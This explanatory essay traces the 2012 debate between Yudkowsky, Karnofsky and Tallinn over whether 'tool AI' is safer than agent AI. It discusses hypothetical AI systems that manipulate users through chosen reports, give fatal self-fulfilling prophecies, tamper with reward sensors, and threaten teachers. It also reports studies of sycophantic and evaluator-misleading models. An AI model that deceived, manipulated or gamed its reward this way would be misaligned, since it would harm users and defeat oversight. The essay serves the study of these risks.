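# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'" and its arguments against tool safety

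## The proposal that Yudkowsky was answering

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, published the essay *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* on the forum LessWrong on 12 June 2012. It answers one of several objections that Holden Karnofsky had raised against the institute a month earlier. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. He proposed that an advanced AI could work like Google Maps, calculating a plan and showing it to a person without carrying it out. If such a machine was possible, and much safer than an AI that carries out its own plans, the institute had put its effort into the more dangerous design.

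The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small non-profit that worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to solve problems across many domains. In Karnofsky's summary, the institute argued that an AGI would probably have a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number used to rank outcomes. The AGI would reshape the world to push that number up, and people would be unable to stop it. The institute also argued that the things humans value are a tiny subset of what a utility function could favour, so an AGI whose function was written without great care would in effect wipe humanity out. It called an AI "Friendly" if its utility function fit what humans want, and "Friendly AI" also became its name for the research.

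GiveWell took up this subject because donors kept asking about it. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor. GiveWell was then concentrating on areas such as international aid. It later opened a branch, GiveWell Labs, that would consider any cause and so could consider the institute. The institute's work gave an evaluator little to measure. In Karnofsky's notes of a 2011 interview, the first activity that staff listed was a planned panel of experts on subjects such as nutrition. So when Karnofsky wrote up his view, he wrote mostly about the institute's arguments and the competence of the people making them.

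### The second objection

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, contains three objections to the institute's case. The first is that an AGI built to maximize a supposedly Friendly utility function would, with more than 90% probability, turn out as badly as an unfriendly one, even after a hundred experts had checked the design. The second, which is the main subject of Yudkowsky's essay, is that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". The third is that the institute's picture of the future is too specific to be likely.

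Google Maps is the model for the tool. It considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change some settings and get another. Karnofsky's point is that the program gains nothing if the driver accepts its suggestion, so it has no reason to trick anyone. He then stated the contrast as two short sets of instructions:

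- A tool works out which action A would score highest on some parameter P, given the data set D it already has. Then it summarises the calculation for the user: what A is, what would probably happen along the way, which other actions also score well.
- An agent makes the same calculation. Then it executes A.

The first step is the same for tools and agents. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose which second step to write whenever they can separate it from the first, as they can in nearly all existing software. Watson, IBM's question-answering program, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. A tool does calculate which action *would* maximize P, but its code contains no instruction to bring about a high P. Karnofsky therefore considered it a category error to say that a tool "wants" something, and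 thought nobody should expect its summary to be deceptive.

Karnofsky thought a tool was the natural default for AGI, because intelligence seemed to him to consist of considering actions and scoring them before doing any of them, though he was not highly confident of this. The practical benefit would be feedback, since people could inspect the tool's reasoning and try out a utility function on paper before giving it to an AI that acts. They might even use the tool to work on Friendliness itself.

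Karnofsky briefly answered three objections he had heard. The first was that AGI will come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program must end up as an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that a program gathering data is already acting. He took the data set D as fixed, and said the tool could recommend collecting more data without doing it. The third was that people will race to build agents because agents bring power. He answered that people who did this would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to pause to apply a theory of Friendliness.

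It bothered Karnofsky that he could find "practically no public content" from the institute on any of this. A 2012 overview by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the institute, mentioned a machine that only answers questions and referred readers to a paper on its dangers, but he read that paper as assuming an agent locked in a box. A 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, which people often recommended to him, defined an AI as a system with goals, which was the premise in dispute. The nearest thing to a discussion was Yudkowsky's earlier post *Dreams of Friendliness*, which held that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found the passage vague, and it did not address the fact that a lot of software already searches for good answers and only displays them.

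### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

The idea was a year old by then. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces it to Karnofsky's discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. The record of that discussion, Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), covers a call on 10 May and six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply at all to what actually happened.

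On the phone, Karnofsky asked why a computer that can calculate the results of different actions could not simply report them. Tallinn replied that the calculation also had to be safe, because a powerful enough program might convert the planet into computing hardware to produce or check its answer. Karnofsky offered arithmetic as a counterexample by email. Once people knew how to mechanise it, computers surpassed them almost immediately, without rewriting their own code or seeking more resources, and he suggested that the same might happen with prediction.

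Tallinn had not considered that case, and a day later he sorted such "limited oracles" into three scenarios:

1. The oracle cannot foresee what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Then it is not really more powerful than its makers.
2. It can foresee this better than its developers can, and it makes the changes. This is the runaway self-improvement that the institute feared.
3. It could improve itself but does not.

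Karnofsky's machine belongs in the third category, which Tallinn thought was unstable because somebody could connect a trivial "master" program to the oracle, intentionally or through a bug. The program would need no intelligence of its own, since the oracle would supply all of it. Tallinn's example was a loop that repeatedly queries the oracle for which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them.

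Karnofsky conceded that the predictor would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He was more afraid of a person using it to take over the world than of a stray master program. But he saw no need for special mechanisms to restrain it. Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless someone connects the car to it, and he thought doing so would be neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

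On 18 May he wrote out the machine as a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. The "Google Maps AGI", as the two men called it, runs like this:

1. It takes the user's request and constructs a utility function from it. Karnofsky assumed only a human level of skill at understanding what the speaker wants.
2. It goes through a fixed list of all possible actions. For each one, a component named `prediction_function` forecasts the outcome from a fixed data set, larger than any human could process.
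3. It scores the forecast with the utility function. If the score beats the best so far, it stores the new score and the action that earned it.
4. At the end of the list it passes the winning action to `report`, which breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

In symbols, with A for the list of actions, D for the data, f for the predictor and U for the utility function, the program finds

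a* = argmax over a in A of U(f(a, D))

and then reports a*. Only f, Karnofsky thought, would have to do something beyond what people and computers could already manage. Yudkowsky later objected to the list of all possible actions and to the apparent simplicity of `report`.

Karnofsky's pseudocode already does most of what a master program would do, which is awkward given Tallinn's warning. His first sketch, five days earlier, had only two lines, which predicted the outcome of a hypothetical action and printed the prediction. The new version also searches for the best action, so making it a master program would only require replacing the last line with one that executes a*. When Tallinn asked whether it would be rather trivial to extend the machine in this way, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", since a program that can only send packets of data might achieve less than a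 well-funded human. His case for safety thus depends heavily on how people would choose to use the machine.

Tallinn also worried about `prediction_function` itself. If the machine really was an AGI, he wrote, this component was "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it. He suspected that the machine was either a narrow AI, safe because it fell well below human level at something crucial such as programming or modelling people, or a full oracle that looked safe because he and Karnofsky were only imagining narrow uses. Karnofsky did not accept this choice, arguing that people weigh up actions without performing them and that a computer could do the same with a mathematical formula. This is a fair answer to the objection that predicting must involve interfering with the world, but it leaves open what the formula is and whether it could be powerful enough to count as an AGI.

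Tallinn and Karnofsky ended their exchange on 24 June still disagreeing. Tallinn restated Karnofsky's view as being nearly certain that the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another class of AGI. He put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position. He thought narrow AI would most likely make the institute's work irrelevant before any AGI existed, and he gave the Google Maps design most of the remaining probability for AGI. He concluded, as quoted in the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, that they disagreed much more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computer science.

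### Tool, oracle and agent

An agent carries out the actions it selects, a tool displays them, and an oracle answers questions. These distinctions become less clear when applied to particular machines.

A route planner is a simple example of a tool. It finds a route and draws it without taking into account what the driver will do on seeing it. If the same planner is part of a driverless car, the whole system is an agent. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* stated the general rule that if planning really is separate from both displaying and executing, anyone can turn a tool into an agent, or an agent into a tool, by switching between the instruction to display the plan and the instruction to execute it.

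Tallinn had mentioned a question-answerer built to maximize the probability that its answers are true as an example of an implicit goal. This design is ambiguous. The program might pick the statement s most likely to be true given its data, P(s | D), or the statement most likely to be true given both its data and the fact that it has announced s, P(s | D, s announced). Asked about a shaky bank, the second program can do well by announcing that the bank will fail this week, because the announcement starts the run that makes it true. It affects the world through its readers, even though it only answers questions. Commenters in the same thread disagreed about which program engineers would end up building. One thought that the second kind would need a special architecture that nobody would build by accident. Another replied that a general predictor would take its own behaviour into account by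 default, since that behaviour is part of the world and the predictor has plenty of data on it.

The third case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far, and chooses the output with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Suppose, though, that its outputs went only to a monitor. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a thread that reposted the objection for discussion, took Karnofsky's tools to be machines with no actuators except a display, and by that standard this AIXI is a tool. By Karnofsky's own two steps it is an agent. It has no second step that summarises a finished calculation. Whatever appears on the screen is itself the action, selected for the reward that should follow once someone has read it. (Karnofsky later sketched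 a different machine, which would print AIXI's policy for people to inspect.)

These cases bear on a dispute in the 2012 LessWrong threads over whether "tool" was only a new name for an oracle. Karnofsky insisted that it was not. He said the discussions of oracles he had seen described an unfriendly AI trapped in a box, while his exchange with Tallinn suggested an AI whose carefully designed utility function leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully. A tool, he said, was neither, because it had no driving utility function. One commenter under the reposted objection answered that "oracle" had always meant an AI with a utility function for answering questions, and cited old posts as evidence. Another called a general-purpose tool incoherent, arguing that a program that solves only prespecified problems is a narrow AI, and one that can tell which consequences matter to people has already solved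 Friendliness. A more sympathetic reader took Karnofsky to mean a decision procedure that runs for one step on whatever utilities the user supplies, returns its choice, and leaves the rest to people.

Karnofsky's earlier words give little support to a distinction between tools and oracles. In 2011 he introduced the idea to Tallinn as "what some call 'Oracle AI'", and two weeks later he described the Google Maps AGI as a form of oracle. The distinction is real, though, and a commenter under Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) explained it clearly. An oracle has a persistent utility function that concerns giving good advice, whereas a tool applies a measure to the options for one question and does not optimize how anyone receives the result. The pseudocode fits this description of a tool, because its utility function ranks actions and does not influence the wording of the report.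 But a user who types a question and reads a reply cannot see the difference, which holds only if the reporting step is a fixed routine. Armstrong accepted that tools and oracles were different, but he judged a superintelligent tool only slightly safer than a free agent and thought the oracle the more sensible design to pursue.

Yudkowsky disagreed about the name and called the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He made four points about it, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, who also wrote for the institute. First, he argued that building such an oracle would need mostly the same insights, and nearly the same team, as building a Friendly agent. Second, the proposal sounds much less safe once someone tries to replace its English phrases with mathematics. Third, it was never so obvious a solution that the institute was negligent in not discussing it. Fourth,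 choosing between designs like these is a job for full-time specialists in Friendly AI.

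## How choosing and explaining a plan becomes optimization

Yudkowsky's second point, that a tool sounds less safe once someone replaces the English with mathematics, takes up the most technical part of *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Both men accepted that a tool optimizes when it picks a plan, since it searches among options for one that scores high on some measure. Yudkowsky's further claim was that a powerful tool will probably end up optimizing what it tells the user as well, and through that the user's behaviour. His argument comes down to four premises:

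1. No planner can check every possible action, so the plan it returns depends on how it searches as well as on its goal.
2. Karnofsky's pseudocode relies on four components, and nobody had explained how to build any of them.
3. A strong plan may be beyond its user's understanding, so the reporting step, which turns the plan into something to read, has to select what to say.
4. A program that selects reports by their effect on the reader is optimizing over the reader.

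The last premise is nearly true by definition. Most of the disagreement was over whether a tool would have to select its reports that way.

### Searching without checking everything

Karnofsky's program goes through a list of all possible actions. Google Maps cannot check every route because there are far too many. Yudkowsky would have started with A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of the places it has reached and scores each one as f = g + h, where g is the distance travelled to get there and h is an estimate of the distance remaining. It always continues from the place with the lowest f. If h never overestimates, the first complete route that A* returns is the shortest.

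When A* is too slow, programmers can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate by some w greater than 1, so that f = g + w·h. This favours places that look close to the destination and usually finishes sooner, but the route may no longer be the shortest. Suppose that w = 1.5, the shortest route has length 10, and h never overestimates. Until the search ends, some place on the shortest route is still on the list, and its h is at most 10 − g. Its score is therefore at most g + 1.5 × (10 − g), which is never more than 15. A finished route's score is just its length, and the program returns it only when no score on the list is lower. Any route it returns therefore has length at most 15.

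A made-up map with two roads shows the effect. The first road has length 4 so far and a correctly estimated 6 to go. The second has length 9 so far and an estimated 2 to go, though the true figure is 3. Plain A* scores them 10 and 11, so it follows the first road and returns a route of length 10. With the same map, goal and estimates but w = 1.5, the scores are 13 and 12, so the program follows the second road and returns a route of length 12.

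A slightly longer drive harms nobody, and one commenter objected that "There are no dark secrets lurking in the soul of A*". This is true of A* on a road map, where programmers have already reduced the world to a network of places and distances. But Karnofsky proposed a general planner. For a problem like curing a disease, Yudkowsky expected the answer to depend on both the goal and everything that makes some answers easier for the program to find. A person who had read only the utility function could not predict which plan would come out. Checking the goal is therefore not enough to establish that the plan is safe, although this unpredictability does not by itself make the plan dangerous.

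Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. He pointed out that the consequences of every turn are exactly known, yet there was still no "God's Algorithm" giving the shortest solution to every position. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to show how to solve every position in 20 or fewer. His dates are about right, since the Cube went on international sale in 1980, Michael Reid proved the lower limit in 1995, and Tomas Rokicki and colleagues proved the upper one in 2010. But he was wrong to suggest that nobody could work out the minimum number of moves for a given position. Richard Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, had already found shortest solutions to ten random positions. He used a relative of A*, with estimates from large precomputed tables that never exceed the true number of moves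 remaining. Doing this for all 43 quintillion positions remained out of reach.

The correction does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument. Karnofsky had imagined a human-quality prediction method running on better hardware, but people solved the Cube in 20 moves by studying its structure and writing programs that search differently from a brain, not just by thinking harder. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to outdo people would have to do original computer science and write its own code. A later reader called this the crux and doubted it, because the human brain may itself run one general learning method that picks up specialised procedures as it goes. Even so, those procedures would do much of the planning, and nobody would have inspected them in advance. Another commenter wrote that a system that does extended research and writes programs for its own experiments seems both more effective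 and riskier than a chess program with one fixed search.

### Four missing components

Where Karnofsky saw one hard component, the predictor, Yudkowsky counted four that were "magical", by which he meant that nobody had yet said how they work:

- one that understands what the user wants and turns it into a utility function;
- a model of the world that predicts what each action would lead to;
- a planner that finds good actions without trying them all;
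- a function that explains the result to the user.

The pseudocode omits the third and loops over every action instead. It includes the fourth only as a single word, `report`, and most of the argument over manipulation is about what `report` would have to do.

### What to put in the report

Yudkowsky gave two examples of answers that are hard to explain. In the first, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, recommends moving a pawn. The full answer to "Why?" is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position the program has scored. In the second, a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, but people cannot work out for themselves even that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. In both cases a complete printout would be accurate but almost useless, so a useful report has to leave out nearly everything.

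Karnofsky replied in the comments that the display needs no goal. He suggested printing the plan with "some fixed algorithm" that no utility function drives, and answering questions about its effects in the same way. He thus accepted that something must select what to say, but denied that the selection must depend on the reader's reaction. Yudkowsky thought such a design was conceivable but hard. He argued that people who ask about a plan's effects mean the effects they care about. His example was a plan to free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A program that has no information about people valuing music may not mention this. If it reports every changed file to avoid leaving anything out, the report will be too long for the user to finish.

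Karnofsky offered Google Maps as a counterexample. It does not think as he does, and he could not understand a dump of its calculations, but the route map still lets him understand its suggestion. Other commenters added that the program has no concept of a user. One challenged Yudkowsky to show how its route-finding could threaten anybody, and another answered that the real Google Maps was irrelevant because the discussion was about AGI.

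One reply in the thread explains that the display works so well because programmers already knew that drivers want to see a line on a map, and built that in. For a tool that works in every field, they would have to define "useful" so that the computer could discover that a map is useful for one question and something else is useful for the next. An opponent of Yudkowsky's pointed out that many fields already have a standard form of report, such as a blueprint for a transistor. Fixed displays like these can cover a lot of useful work without any model of the reader. They help least with a plan that crosses several fields, or whose worst effect has no place in the standard form.

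### The patient and the prophecy

Suppose the designers give up on fixed displays and have the program score its possible reports. Choosing the score is difficult. Yudkowsky takes his example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program outputs a report that death is near and unavoidable, with a stated reliability of 99.999%. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no treatment cost.

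An example with invented numbers illustrates two kinds of failure. A treatment cures 80% of the people who take it, and nobody recovers without it. The program can issue one of three reports, of which the first two forecast recovery and the third forecasts death.

| Report | Patients who take the treatment | Patients cured | Forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: the treatment cures 80% of those who take it | 50% | 40% | 40% |
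| False: the treatment is certain to work | 90% | 72% | 72% |
| Prophecy: you will die soon whatever you do | almost none | 1% at most | 99% |

A program that scores reports by the number of cures picks the lie. If it scores them by whether the forecast comes true, it picks the prophecy, which is fatal because patients believe it and give up treatment. It doesn't pick the honest report under either score. Asking for probabilities does not solve the problem. A common penalty for forecasts is the average squared error, which is 0.24 for an accurate forecast of a 40% chance of recovery and about 0.01 for an accurate forecast of a 99% chance of death. The penalty is lower when the outcome is more predictable, and the program can make the outcome more predictable through what it tells the patient. Yudkowsky added that scoring by the user's happiness would put pressure on the program to talk people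 into taking drugs.

One reader proposed forbidding self-fulfilling prophecies, so that no suggestion could rest on a prediction that depends on the suggestion itself. Another replied that this would leave nothing working, because the point of a planner is to find a prophecy of something good that comes true because people act on it. That reply goes too far, since a route planner can predict how long a drive will take *if* the driver takes a certain road, without predicting whether the driver will be persuaded. Karnofsky's first step likewise uses existing data to work out what an action would do. A program limited to such conditional statements would not need self-fulfilling prophecies. It would still have to choose which true statements to show, and if it chooses them by how many cures result, it can mislead by leaving things out.

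### An obedient user and a naive machine

A more inventive suggestion came from a commenter, who took Karnofsky to mean that the machine should replace the user in its model of the world with a similar person who always follows its recommendations. It would then find the instructions that work best for this simulated person and show them to the real user. In the invented example, the simulated patients always take the treatment when asked, so 80% recover whether or not the report exaggerates. The proposal challenges the step in the argument from selecting reports to influencing readers, because the program never predicts how the real reader will react.

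Yudkowsky called the idea ingenious in a certain sense, and close to things he had considered himself. He asked how the machine would report the actions, whether it would give reasons, and whether anyone would check for systematic differences between outcomes in the altered model and the true one. The last question matters most, because a course of drugs could cure everyone who finishes it and badly harm those who stop halfway. A planner that assumes perfect obedience would not account for that harm. Someone else noticed that if the goal is a happy user, the simplest instruction to an obedient one is "be happy". Another commenter remarked that useless suggestions like this are a much smaller problem than the end of all life.

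The same commenter proposed "hardwiring" the AI to be extremely naive about how easy its user is to manipulate. Yudkowsky told him to delete "hardwiring" from his vocabulary. He argued that no line of code has more force than any other, and that a programmer either knows how to write the function or does not.

Another reader defended the word with an example from chess. A programmer can add a patch that moves the light-squared bishop out of danger whenever it is threatened, with only the king's safety taking priority. Yudkowsky asked whether the program would assume that its opponent also valued the bishop or knew about the patch. Deep Blue saved time by skipping lines of play that a sensible opponent would avoid, so it needed a model of the opponent's goals. If the patched program assumed that its opponent didn't know about the patch, Kasparov would soon notice the odd behaviour and keep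 threatening the bishop to gain an advantage. The reader had already conceded that a patch might make an AI stupid in some respects and easy to manipulate. His point was that the program would not rebel against the patch, and the two agreed that they probably did not disagree.

Designers can therefore build in a blind spot about how people respond to the program's reports, but this has drawbacks, and whether it would help depends on the rest of the design. If the program assumes that half of all patients take the treatment whatever they read, the lie and the honest report both score 40% for cures, so the score doesn't favour the honest one. Under the other score, the program would still announce death, because it now expects 60% of patients to die and only 40% to recover. A general planner would also need to predict people well for other purposes, so it would be hard to stop it from predicting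 how they respond to its reports.

### Models trained on approval

Nobody in the thread had a system to test these claims on. Chatbots now provide some evidence, although they work differently from the machine Yudkowsky described. During training, their developers reward answers that people like, which selects for such answers without the developers having to write a program that models the reader and searches through possible reports.

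*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

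Flattery is fairly easy to notice, and OpenAI corrected it within days, the kind of feedback Karnofsky expected to keep tools safe. Errors are harder to notice when they become more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models with human feedback by a standard method and gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the answers were correct. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. The researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone, and the judges were short of time, as many users are.

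In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded almost 77,000 participants on 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This resembles the program that scores its reports by cures, except that the researchers deliberately chose persuasion as the score.

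These results support the fourth premise better than Yudkowsky's own examples could. They also show that a system can shape its reports to the reader without explicitly searching over the reader's reactions, so the lack of a user model in the code is weak reassurance. However, they do not show that every tool must learn from approval.

### Answers that people can check

Some answers can be checked without relying on the AI's explanation of them. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. A reader must still check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but after that a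 flattering or confident explanation cannot make a false proof pass.

This means the fourth premise does not follow from the third. A user can have good grounds to accept an answer far beyond their understanding, provided that checking it is much easier than finding it. The Rubik's Cube is another example, since anybody can test a 20-move solution by making the moves. Yudkowsky's protein is a mixed case. A laboratory can make the molecule and measure its shape without knowing why the planner chose it, but finding out whether it cures cancer safely takes trials on patients. The only way to test a plan to reform an economy or win a war may be to carry it out, so the user must again rely on the report.

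## Whether "tool AI" was specified well enough to call safe

Karnofsky answered most of these difficulties in ordinary language, saying for example that a fixed routine will display the plan or that the user will check it. Yudkowsky complained in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that sentences like these do not describe a machine. People who wonder whether a "tool" would do something harmful tend to think about what the word means, notice that the harm does not sound like showing someone a plan, and stop worrying. The actual program would have a camera for input, a monitor for output and some criterion for choosing what to put on the monitor, and its safety would depend on that criterion. He wrote that telling it to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English", which does not specify the criterion.

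Yudkowsky backed up his criticism by offering to point out the vague parts of any specification someone wrote and, once the design was precise enough, to show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He wanted a judge because, in his experience, designers who hear how their design fails reply that they meant something else. The offer is a prediction about specifications that nobody had written, so it can't count as evidence against them. Someone could also make the same offer about Friendly AI, which the institute had not specified either. Karnofsky admitted in the comments that he had offered little formal precision himself, but felt that the burden was on the institute.

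### How dangerous Yudkowsky thought tools were

Readers could take the argument to mean that tools are as dangerous as agents, that nobody has shown them to be safe, or that the idea is incoherent. Yudkowsky did not think it incoherent, since his essay allows that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design. How dangerous he thought tools were is less clear. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, which appears in the thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, he wrote that a tool AI designed by Marcus Hutter would kill Hutter just as AIXI would, and that an advanced tool that goes wrong is mostly indistinguishable from an advanced agent that goes wrong. But he also wrote that he did not mean "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential".

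Yudkowsky held that the safety of tools was unproven, and he also strongly presumed that an arbitrary design is deadly. He described the outlook he thought Hutter lacked as "Most math kills you, safe math is rare and hard". Without this presumption, someone could accept that tools are unproven and go on testing them, expecting a new program to be harmless until it misbehaves, as most software is. Yudkowsky never estimated how large the safety differential was, although a donor choosing between research programmes would have wanted to know.

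### An AIXI that only prints its policy

Karnofsky tried once to specify tool AI precisely, in a comment under the essay. He described how people might use an efficient approximation of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, as a tool. He chose AIXI because Hutter had defined it exactly, though he did not think it was a promising route to AGI.

1. A program uses Hutter's equation to compute the best policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation.
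2. It prints the policy by a fixed method and answers questions about the policy's effects by another fixed method, using AIXI's own probabilities. It contains no code for carrying the policy out.
3. People examine the policy. If it looks destructive they change the program, for instance by changing what it maximizes, and run it again.
4. Once the policy looks safe and desirable, they carry it out by other means. After enough successes they can automate more of the process.

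Karnofsky claimed that this would be better than developing a theory of Friendliness before any AGI existed, because people would learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the first step. In simplified form, AIXI gives a policy π the score

V(π) = Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

Here q ranges over the programs that reproduce everything the machine has observed, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward that q predicts if the machine follows π. The reward is a number that arrives on an input channel. A designer can replace it with any other function of the inputs, but the formula has no term for a patient or a house.

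Suppose a factory owner wants clean air and scores a machine's policies by the reading on a sensor. Cleaning the air gives a good reading on 95 days out of 100, but taping over the sensor gives one every day, so taping scores higher. Yudkowsky illustrated this gap between the goal and the measurement with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can form small moving patterns called gliders. He said nobody knew how to specify a program, even one with unlimited computing power, that would aim at making gliders whatever form its model of the grid took. One reader thought designers could do this if they knew the grid's rules, but agreed there was a problem if they knew only what seeing a glider was like.

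Karnofsky's third step is a reasonable answer to the tape, because an owner who reads "cover the sensor" will reject the policy. But it works only if the owner can read the policy, and Yudkowsky also denied that the owner could. AIXI's prediction is a weighted sum over all its programs, one of which might represent the world as atoms and another as something no person has ever thought of. The policy itself is a series of raw output signals. He thought some other kind of planner could conceivably be readable, but that it was impossible with AIXI.

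The fixed method for answering questions about effects can give the same description to outcomes that people value very differently, as Yudkowsky illustrated with the overwritten music files. In his second example, two plans both get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one destroys her music collection. If the machine describes both outcomes as "grandmother rescued", its user has no way to choose between them. Designing a language that always distinguishes such outcomes requires knowing a good deal about what people value, and Karnofsky had hoped that a tool would make this work unnecessary.

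One commenter thought Karnofsky had conceded too much, because AIXI's predictions come from programs and people can read programs. The machine could print a sample of the futures it expects and the programs that generated them. If its inputs included Wikipedia, it could show likely future versions of Wikipedia, which would reveal a lot about what a policy would do. In AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, each output comes from a single program of limited length, with a proof supporting its value estimate. Programmers could reject any program they did not understand and move on to the next best one. Because AIXI favours short programs, the commenter expected them to be obscure, but not incomprehensible.

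This makes "impossible" look too strong. But a sampled future that contains only good sensor readings would not expose the tape. Rejecting candidates until one looks acceptable is also dangerous, because the more candidates people review, the more likely they are to reach one whose fault they cannot see. Another reader asked whether the machine would treat its own printout as an action. If it did, it would be an agent that acts through its reader. If it did not, it was unclear what the programs inside it, which take actions as inputs, would be evaluating.

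Yudkowsky had promised to show how a precise design would kill people. He showed that this design could not represent what its users wanted and that they probably could not read its plans. These problems are good reasons not to build it, but they do not show that it would hurt anyone who refused to follow a plan they couldn't read.

### Reference class tennis

Karnofsky replied that both problems sounded very hard in the abstract, but that software developers had solved them repeatedly. Google Maps, for example, also works from limited inputs. Its developers built it, looked at what it did and revised it, rather than proving it safe before they first ran it. This approach seemed to him quicker and safer, and he asked why AGI should be different.

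Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each person compares AI to a different set of past cases and treats that set as decisive. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it to technologies that improve exponentially. Yudkowsky preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was more favourable to oracles, because the two would take a particular design and try to work out what it would do.

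Yudkowsky offered his own example, an entry in Netflix's competition to predict film ratings that blended 107 algorithms. He called it the winning entry, though it actually won an interim prize in 2007, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for understanding it. Yudkowsky's own plans for a Friendly AI also required programmers to understand parts of it during development. He expected this to cause perhaps 30% of the total trouble and thought his plans might fail there. Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's agent therefore shared the large unsolved problem of making an AI understandable to people.

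Some readers disliked the tennis label. Yudkowsky's definition included using an analogy to shut down further argument, and one commenter objected that this made anyone who played the game wrong by definition. Another asked whether Karnofsky had really done any of the things in the definition. Yudkowsky said that people obviously did have rival analogies. He thought Google Maps was a poor match for AGI but accepted that this was open to dispute, and he saw only small, forgivable traces of shutting down argument.

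Karnofsky asked for examples of existing programs for which testing and revising had failed and developers had needed something closer to proof. One commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation software. Another pointed out that cryptographic proofs can also fail. A proof may treat the computer as an abstract machine, while an attacker recovers the secret key by measuring how long a real computer takes or what radiation it gives off. Cryptography therefore supports careful work before release but gives only weak support for relying on proof.

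### What Marcus Hutter had accepted

Yudkowsky's one example of a designer precise enough to see the danger was Hutter. According to the essay, Hutter realised after talking to people from the institute that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. When a commenter wrote to Hutter to check, he replied, "I never said that," and added, "These are mainly open questions."

Yudkowsky told the commenter to publish the denial. He suggested that Hutter had been persuaded and later forgot, but acknowledged that he might have misremembered the conversation himself. He clearly recalled Hutter responding to the concern by inventing a variant of AIXI that optimized only for the next few seconds, and so would keep pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance. Carl Shulman remembered overhearing a similar conversation, but with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.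 Nobody else confirmed the story about Hutter, and the sentence is still in the essay.

Hutter's book on AIXI, which another commenter quoted, supports part of the claim. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers to increase their rewards, but he did not write there that AIXI would kill anyone. With no people to manipulate, he thought AIXI might hack its reward signal directly but would probably resist, as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking would be unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

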